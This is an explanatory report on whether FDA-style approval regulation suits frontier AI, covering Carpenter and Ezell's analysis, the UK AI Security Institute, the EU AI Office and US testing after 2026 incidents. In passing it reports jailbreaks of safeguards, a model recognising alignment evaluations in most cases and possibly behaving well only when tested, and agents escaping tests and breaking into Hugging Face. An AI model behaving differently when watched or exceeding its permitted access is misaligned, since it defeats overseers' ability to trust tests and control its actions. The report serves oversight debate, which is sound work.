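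The effect on drug testing will take longer to appear. Many of the drugs that reached the FDA in 2026 had started human trials before Kennedy took office, when companies were designing their studies for different reviewers.

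## Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. In July 2026, a departing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system that October, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

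Carpenter examined the idea of an FDA for AI first in a solo draft and then with Carson Ezell, also of Harvard. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether approval regulation could work for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They think the conditions for it may not exist yet but could develop. They do not argue that AI needs approval regulation, or that it is the best way to regulate drugs.

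### Why a veto and mandatory tests reinforce each other

Under approval regulation, the regulator's veto depends on test results, whereas many governments control entry to a market by demanding a fee or a form. Because the regulator needs particular results to make its decision, it has a reason to check how firms run their tests and the leverage to set rules for them. The regulator can use the results as evidence for a refusal and for other tasks, such as deciding what a label must say. It usually wants stronger evidence than a firm would require before launching its own product, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Carpenter and Ezell think most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than from the decision.

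The veto also affects firms with nothing under review. A drug company makes the most money from its newest products, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Those approvals may be likelier and quicker if regulators think well of the company. This helps explain why drug makers in the 1950s gave way to the FDA on matters where its legal authority was doubtful, such as brochures for doctors.

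The same reasoning should apply to AI companies, which replace their products much faster. But a veto over release gives a regulator less power over a developer that can profit from a model without releasing it, for instance by using it to write code or do research. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that someone could steal an unreleased AI model or develop a similar one, whereas a failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf. This raises the question of whether a regulator should also approve large training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual approach in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually perhaps need permission.

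### Identifiable products and firms

A molecule stays the same after approval, and the law defines which molecules count as new drugs. An AI model is harder to define because other people can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to new tools, and either step can change how dangerous it is. Carpenter (2024) warns in his solo draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that a broad definition would give inspectors too much to cover and a narrow one would let dangerous models through. Unclear boundaries also make evidence hard to pool. Results from thousands of patients on one molecule can be combined, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

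In July 2026, US officials preparing a voluntary review of new models had still not settled what counts as a frontier model, according to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The FDA has similar trouble with medical AI. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearHealth, criticizes the agency for treating software that developers can retrain as just another medical device. One program can identify 124 findings on chest X-rays abroad but has US authorization for only five.

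In medicine, patents and the high cost of development make the responsible firm easy to identify. The makers of the leading AI models are also well known. The many organizations that adapt and deploy those models pose more difficulty, because they can add risk but may lack the money, expertise or access to test for it. Drug companies also have regulatory departments, largely because they are regulated, and these departments' records make the companies easier to observe. Carpenter and Ezell found the beginnings of something similar at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had assigned staff to document how they assess catastrophic risks.

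### Tests that measure risk

Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle. Pharmacologists know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can detect the damage, count the cases and estimate the odds. Carpenter explains what a regulator needs with a simple model from insurance, in which the total harm by time t is

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the harm from one event. To use the model, a regulator must know how often the events happen and how the harm varies between them. In medicine, it took a century or more to learn this for most drugs. Nobody has the records to estimate either for an AI system that designs and releases a biological weapon.

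AI companies rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, and point out that testers mostly look for problems they have already imagined. The stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. As a partial remedy, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models write detailed accounts of harms that have not yet happened, much as military academies run war games. He adds that a scenario in which the world ends does not automatically justify the strictest possible rule.

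He also suggests borrowing the surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as tumor size does for survival. The AI equivalent might be how easily testers can jailbreak a model, meaning get past its safeguards. One automated method he cites often needed fewer than twenty attempts. Researchers can check tumor size against actual deaths, but they have no catastrophes to check a jailbreak score against.

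Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that training might lead models to behave well in tests and differently in use. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Drug testing does not have this problem, because a molecule does not act differently when it is being tested.

Supporters and opponents of regulation largely agree that the science of testing AI is immature. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which favors mandatory checks by private verifiers, concedes that testers do not yet know how much testing is enough to call a system safe. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* concludes from similar doubts that a government certificate would give "a false sense of security".

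### Visible testing and visible development

The FDA knows about a drug trial before it starts, because the company must register the drug, and hospitals and outside statisticians are usually involved. Even with this oversight, companies that promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 had completed only 26 of them five years later. AI developers have had weaker duties to document their tests and good commercial reasons to keep the results private.

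Evaluators' access has improved since 2024, but publication has lagged behind. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers can at least see how much they must take on trust.

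Development is even harder to observe. A company can rarely sell a new medicine in secret, since insurers and doctors would have to recognize it, but an AI developer can build a new model without announcing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs" and announces a plan to place outside evaluators in the company.

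In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic voluntarily published charts of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's included three unreleased models, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

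Carpenter and Ezell hoped that regulators could detect new models through the enormous computing power that training requires. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed less than that. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring computing power, though another user replied that the strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more models but would also cover many more developers.

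### A supportive industry structure

Approval regulation probably works best with a manageable number of firms. The drug industry is large, but only some companies work on any one disease. The high cost of training frontier models could leave AI with a few dominant developers, though more efficient methods and cheap modifications could allow many. The disclosure about Claude is some evidence that there will be many.

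The FDA also depends on doctors who decide what to prescribe, insurers who decide what to pay for, and courts that award damages. These institutions developed partly independently of the agency, and AI has no close equivalent yet. Foreign rules also matter more for AI than for drugs, because AI harms could spread across borders and developers could move to countries with laxer rules. The drug precedent is mildly encouraging, since European regulators eventually moved toward the stricter American standards.

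### Science, crises and most of a century

In their 2024 paper, Carpenter and Ezell present crises as only one of the causes of FDA regulation. They write that regulation also depended heavily on developments in pharmacology, statistics, clinical trials and cancer treatment. These developments, "combined with particular regulatory crises", led to premarket review in the 1930s and to the 1962 amendments. The evolution took "the better part of a century". Carpenter and Ezell do not mention reputation in this explanation, although Carpenter argued in his book that it was the primary source of the FDA's power.

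The two accounts are compatible if the FDA's scientific standing rested on the new methods. The 1938 law also fits this explanation. Cavers had doubted that the science was ready for full licensing, and the law required only safety tests, which toxicologists could already perform. Carpenter adds that much of the modern system of efficacy review was in place before thalidomide. That is true of how reviewers reasoned, but it overstates the quality of the evidence, given the testimonials that Kelsey found in Merrell's file.

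Carpenter and Ezell advise learning from lighter rules first, such as registration and incident reporting. Some such rules now exist. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. But Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with their own advice, because the most severe AI risks, if they materialized, "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape", and so may call for strict rules from the start. Congress could learn from the elixir because it was still able to act after a hundred deaths.

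### Whether the tests must come first

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, brought together experts on the FDA and AI to discuss the same proposal. When asked whether the country needs an FDA for AI, many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes the agency's past as "a history of public scandals", which is close to the disaster explanation. It finds the FDA model most useful for specific applications of AI, where a regulator can ask if a product works. For general-purpose AI models, it draws more on financial regulation.

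The institute's most original argument is that the gate is a way to produce evidence, including evidence that AI products deliver the benefits their makers claim. Before the FDA existed, people knew little about how drugs worked, and companies later did the research because they could not sell drugs without it. Carpenter and Ezell treat good tests mainly as a precondition for the gate, though they accept that regulation helped create some of the conditions it relies on.

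The FDA's experience partly supports both views. Companies could ignore its advice on trial design until the 1962 law gave them much less choice. But researchers outside the agency, especially at the National Cancer Institute, did much of the work behind phased trials. Gatekeeping power can make companies use good methods, but it may not be enough to get those methods developed.

### Objections to licensing

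Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson set out the best-known case against licensing in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023). They argue that AI is useful in every industry, that existing agencies already know the risks of transport, medicine or policing, and that a regulator for all of it would become "a shadow legislator". Their objection is strong against a single agency for every use of AI, but weaker against a body that tests a few models for a few extreme dangers.

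Carpenter and Ezell also expect regulatory capture, since established companies could help write rules that burden their rivals. AI Now shares the worry. It cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, and notes that an AI regulator might have to rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google while evaluating their products.

The third problem they raise is speed, because companies update AI systems weekly or even daily. A follow-up essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, contrasts the 10 to 15 months a model typically lasts with the 10 to 15 years of developing a drug. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the drug figure includes all the research from discovery onward. Still, a 180-day review, the length set in the 1962 law, would take up roughly half of a model's life. The essay adds that delay can kill. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol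 three years after Europe did, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure.

The essay also says that licensing a tool for producing speech resembles prior restraint (censorship before publication). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation would be constitutional. A court would probably have to settle the question.

### What a young testing body could repeat

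The FDA built its reputation on thousands of decisions. It approved 46 new drugs in 2025, with more than 14,000 in testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*. An AI testing body reviews only a few important models a year, so it has few chances to show good judgment, and one serious mistake could outweigh years of careful work.

Technical reputation is probably the easiest part of the FDA's reputation to repeat in AI. A testing body doesn't need veto power to publish its methods and let outside scientists try them. Because AI changes rapidly, tests go out of date, and competence in testing one model is weaker evidence of competence in testing the next. But rapid change also lets testers find out within months whether their predictions were right, whereas practolol's worst effects took years to appear.

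A record of good results is much harder to build. Kelsey became a hero because thalidomide had gone on sale elsewhere and people could see the harm it did there. Developers often release a model in many countries at once, so if a testing body persuades a company to fix a dangerous flaw, people can't look to another country to see what the flaw would have done. Confidentiality makes good results even harder to demonstrate. The public knew nothing of Kelsey's dispute with Merrell until someone leaked it, but companies already knew from experience how demanding FDA reviewers could be. A testing body could similarly earn developers' respect in private, but legislators would have less evidence of its work.

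A testing body does not need many cases to follow fair procedure. It could publish its criteria and give reasons for its decisions from its first evaluation. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes FDA-style approval but considers informal government vetting worse in some respects, because companies cannot see the standards or appeal.

Independence may be harder to demonstrate. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, thinks that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, works best as a collaborator with industry. Collaboration gets testers access to models, but other audiences may doubt a body that relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests. CAISI's budget is also small, at $15 million, and Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*,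 considers it too small for systematic testing. By comparison, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

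## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested leading models since 2023 but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, had little testing record when it became responsible for enforcing a law that lets the Commission take a model off the European market. If agencies gain power mainly through their reputation, UK AISI should by now be the more powerful of the two.

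### What UK AISI has measured

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it is a directorate inside a government department and has no statute of its own. In 2025 it advertised funding of £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October speech that it had "over a hundred" technical staff (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

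Developers voluntarily let the institute test their models, often before release. Some tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Others measure how hard it is to bypass the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with such things.

In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent. Protections had also improved, and the institute's testers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. But they could still get past the protections of every system they tested, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

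The cybersecurity results of 2026 were more alarming. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, MLex reported. It also succeeded in almost three-quarters of attempts at tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. On December 1 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The institute said it had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

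These results are useful to outsiders because the institute runs the same kinds of tests on competing companies' models and reports the limits of its own experiments. They also show how quickly an AI test can become too easy, since models went from beating the institute's easier network to beating its hardest in under eight months.

The institute reported a more basic problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also from December. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). This makes Carpenter and Ezell's worry about models that behave well only in tests more pressing. The problem affects the cybersecurity results less, because a model that breaks into a network has demonstrated its ability to do so.

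### Developers' cooperation and its limits

Good evidence suggests that developers act on the institute's findings. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it gave the institute's testers versions of the models that would not refuse requests and let them read its safety monitor's reasoning. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

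Repairs like these cost a company little, and it would probably want them anyway. A developer delaying or dropping a profitable model on the institute's advice would be much better evidence of influence. It is similarly unclear whether the perfect compliance with Dunlop's voluntary drug committee showed that the committee had influence.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the institute. Jones describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the British testers. Anthropic gave no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra that week.

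Later that month the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US officials had checked them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

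By early December the access was working again. In a written answer to an MP, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (Reed and Elmore 2026, *USA*).

The institute's competence had not changed between August and October, so its reputation cannot explain why it lost access and got it back. The White House's priorities explain more. Reputation may have helped the institute regain access, because Narayan had something worth lobbying for and the companies had a working relationship to resume. By contrast, no foreign government ever told drug companies to keep their files from Dunlop's committee.

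### Standing with other governments

The United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries followed Britain's example and set up similar institutes within about a year. UK AISI has also provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by about thirty countries. This is some sign of respect for its science, though governments may copy an idea without particularly respecting the first body to try it.

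Most of the strongest praise comes from British politicians. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, called the institute "a global asset" in an exchange with MPs that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also offered its expertise to other countries. The number of countries that accept would be better evidence of the institute's standing abroad than the offer itself.

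In September the US administration asked companies to postpone British tests, which is evidence on the other side, since it would hardly have done so if it considered the tests indispensable. But the White House seems to have wanted its own officials to see the models first, which need not imply a low opinion of the institute's work.

### Parliament, ministers and the missing statute

When the institute was a little over a year old, the Labour government told the Commons science committee that it agreed Britain needed AI legislation and would put the institute on a statutory footing. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening the institute's "voluntary collaboration role". The promise therefore fell far short of giving the institute a veto. A statute can protect a body's existence and budget without letting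 it demand anything from a company.

By July 2025 the emphasis had shifted to existing regulators. When an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Two parliamentary committees pressed for legislation in the autumn of 2026:

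- On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it was concerned mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm. The institute does little work on these subjects, so its record was not much of a qualification.
- On November 18 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which deals directly with frontier models. It praised the institute's "invaluable work" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, reports of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Its list of ten gaps in British law includes the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment.

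The second committee's position is the best evidence that the institute's reputation could lead to legal power, since the MPs wanted the law to guarantee what the institute now gets by consent. But they also stressed that the institute "is not a regulator", and wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risks are acceptable. The Medicines Act of 1968 divided roles similarly.

The committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained in a letter of September 7 to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A body that hopes for new powers from Parliament would normally answer faster, so the institute was either overstretched or not seeking them.

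Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, in a letter of September 23 that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and promised in his October speech to legislate "wherever necessary".

On November 29 the institute wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities might grow beyond people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham publicly read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day, a response few technical bodies could get from a prime minister so quickly, and named the institute as one source of his change of tone.

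What Burnham proposed, however, was international agreement on four principles:

- people can control AI systems and intervene when something goes wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham gave the institute a larger role but no new legal powers. It would publish draft international standards, and companies were asked to work with it. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defenses, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), did not include a separate figure for the institute.

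A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a law requiring independent testing of models before release. He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain set up a new regulator, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

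So the promise of a statute weakened as the institute's record grew, whereas the reputation explanation predicts that it would strengthen. Success may even have made a law less likely, because the institute's work depends on goodwill that ministers are afraid to lose. Dunlop's committee may also have delayed a law, though for a different reason.

Reynolds's fear is reasonable but goes too far as an argument against any law. Britain had no such law in September 2026, and the institute lost access anyway. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Setting those terms would give the institute leverage over products on general sale, but much less over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organizations.

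### The European Union's powers

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union. They must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

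These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require access to the model and its source code to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

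| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Tests before release | Regular, by agreement with developers | Mainly relies on developers' own tests |
| Power to demand documents or access | None | Since August 2026 |
| Consent needed before release | No | No |
| Power to remove a model from the market | None | Since August 2026, through the Commission |
| Fines | None | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

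The EU AI Office does not quite have gatekeeping power, because a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's consent. Its power is more like the FDA's power over drugs already on sale than over new ones. But as in approval regulation, the Act requires developers to test powerful models and lets a public body act on the results.

The Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, narrows the gap a little. Under the code, developers send the office a report on a new model's risks at around the time of release. The office therefore learns about models early, but developers can sell a model while the office's staff are still reading the report.

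### The office's capacity and first inquiries

In 2025 the Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and assistants. Some of them worked on promoting AI research and investment rather than supervising companies. UK AISI had about as many technical experts alone. The AI Office planned to rely on outside contractors for much of its testing, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a model that seems dangerous.

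Outside experts can supply tests, but someone in the office still has to judge whether a test was good enough and defend that judgment if a company goes to court. The American vaccine laboratory's reliance on manufacturers' records before the Cutter incident is a warning.

European access to the most sensitive models was also incomplete in the first weeks after the new powers took effect. In September 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. This is weak evidence of how companies will treat a formal demand from the AI Office, because ENISA is a separate body and Mythos 5.1 was not yet on the European market.

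The first serious test of the powers concerns the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents at Anthropic. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's summary of a Euronews report. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

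The Commission did not need a reputation for technical skill to ask these questions, and the possible fines give the companies good reason to answer. But the cases may depend on the scope of an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers agents that escape during a company's own tests. If they are right, the office has stronger powers over a finished product than over the stage at which these incidents happened.

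### How the EU came to grant the powers

No AI system had killed large numbers of people when European legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and well-known researchers began to warn of extreme risks. Someone defending the disaster explanation could cite this public alarm, but calling a popular product and some open letters a disaster stretches the word as much as calling *The Jungle* one.

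The AI Office cannot have earned the powers either, because the Commission created it only after legislators had settled them. The reputation explanation might still apply to the Commission as a whole, which had fined large technology companies for years under competition law. Legislators could have chosen national authorities instead, since the Act leaves most other AI systems to them. They may have trusted the Commission more, or they may have seen no sense in having 27 countries each try to evaluate the same few American models. Without evidence of what legislators thought of the Commission beforehand, the second reason seems enough to explain the choice.

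Bureaucratic entrepreneurship fits the EU AI Act better than reputation does. The Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, so its officials can draft laws that enlarge their own authority without first winning over a legislator like Copeland or Kefauver. They also had a template in the EU's existing safety rules for products such as machinery and medical devices, which the Act follows. Organized interests also affected the result. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. The final law kept binding rules, but it puts its heaviest duties on only the most powerful models and leaves much of the detail to a code.

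The European case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a regulator needs a deadly event or a long record before it can receive strong powers. The counterexample is weaker for gatekeeping power in the strict sense, because the Act does not require anyone's consent before release.

A legal right to documents could help the AI Office build the expertise it lacks, much as FDA reviewers learned from new drug applications what good and bad evidence looked like. This will take time, and the models change faster than drugs did. If the office has to challenge a developer soon, it may need to rely on more experienced testers, and some of the most experienced work for the UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel anyone.

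## US AI testing after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government took one leading AI model offline for weeks and reportedly delayed another, without any new law from Congress. CAISI, the existing US testing body, played little visible part in either decision. Like its British counterpart, it works by agreement with developers.

### A standards office with a small budget

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a branch of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. It mostly gives advice that companies can ignore, so CAISI, unlike the early FDA, inherited no enforcement work on which to build a reputation.

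OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with the institute, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). The Trump administration at first played down AI safety, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", as FedScoop reports. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up for testing before release. According to stephenvantran's personal blog (2026), developers give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a model can do and not just what it refuses to do.

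For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center, even less than the $15 million that Sexton considered too small.

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the center into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the argument over money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 but would not itself provide the money. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He also proposed lifting a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed to do its job. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger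 the bill.

The committee liked CAISI but had not decided how large it should be. Its unanimous vote is only modest evidence of esteem, because the bill concerned the center's existence and budget and gave it no power to stop a company from doing anything.

CAISI's budget would matter much more if testing became compulsory. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a developer's plan to make CAISI evaluations mandatory, though without a veto. It concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", since the center would have to keep up with every major release. But it noted that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for a government tester to be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

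### Who gained power, step by step

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who gained power |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Nobody in government yet |
| May | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing | CAISI, by consent |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order on frontier AI | Security agencies, above all the National Security Agency |
| Summer | Export controls take Claude Fable offline | The White House |
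| Summer | OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 | The White House, by request |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody directly, but members of Congress propose new powers |
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | The director of national intelligence |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Possibly the state and its courts |
| By December 4 | The force sets a December 31 deadline for hiring auditors | Private auditors, and the force itself |

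### Claude Mythos and the June order

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April because of the model's skill at hacking. Nobody had been hurt, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock describes "a remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the announcement, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Anthropic's report on its own model changed their minds, and the British institute's tests soon supported the report.

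By May 4 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, was saying that models should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted by stephenvantran. The order that followed was much weaker, and organized interests visibly affected its text. Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The final order gave the government 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

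The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works in three steps:

- Security officials build a classified set of tests to measure how well AI models can hack.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
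- Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they help to choose those partners.

Most press accounts describe the 30 days as coming before public release. The text counts them from an earlier point, because a developer may give trusted partners a model before anyone else gets it.

The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the arrangement in consultation with several officials, including the Commerce Secretary acting through the head of NIST. It does not name CAISI, although the center had been testing models before release and had just signed agreements with three more developers. The order also bars using its section on frontier models to create any mandatory license or clearance. The Next Web pointed out that a company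 could opt out.

The choice of the NSA over CAISI can be read as support for the reputation explanation. The order is about hacking, a subject the NSA has been trusted with for decades, so the power may have gone to the body with the stronger reputation for the job. But the NSA also had the secure facilities that classified tests require. The order gives no reasons for the choice, so it is hard to say whether reputation or convenience mattered more.

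### How export controls took Claude Fable offline

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic said it could not practically enforce such a rule, so it shut the models down. Cato says Fable came back weeks later, after private talks with the White House, with new safeguards that more often sent users' requests to a weaker model.

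The controls were apparently a response to a jailbreak of Fable that another private company had reported to the government. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. Cato does not identify those officials. It says the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Around the same time, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

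The White House gained the most influence from these events. The Commerce Department normally handles export controls, so its Secretary probably gained some influence too, but nothing in Cato's account suggests that CAISI's judgment decided the outcome. The government did not need a reputation for technical expertise to take Fable offline, because it had a law that Anthropic could not risk breaking.

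Officials had stopped a product with a law written for another purpose, as the FDA did with the elixir in 1937. After the elixir case, FDA chief Campbell asked Congress for a better law. The White House had less reason to ask for one, because the export controls worked and it could impose them without anyone else's agreement.

### Cato's objection

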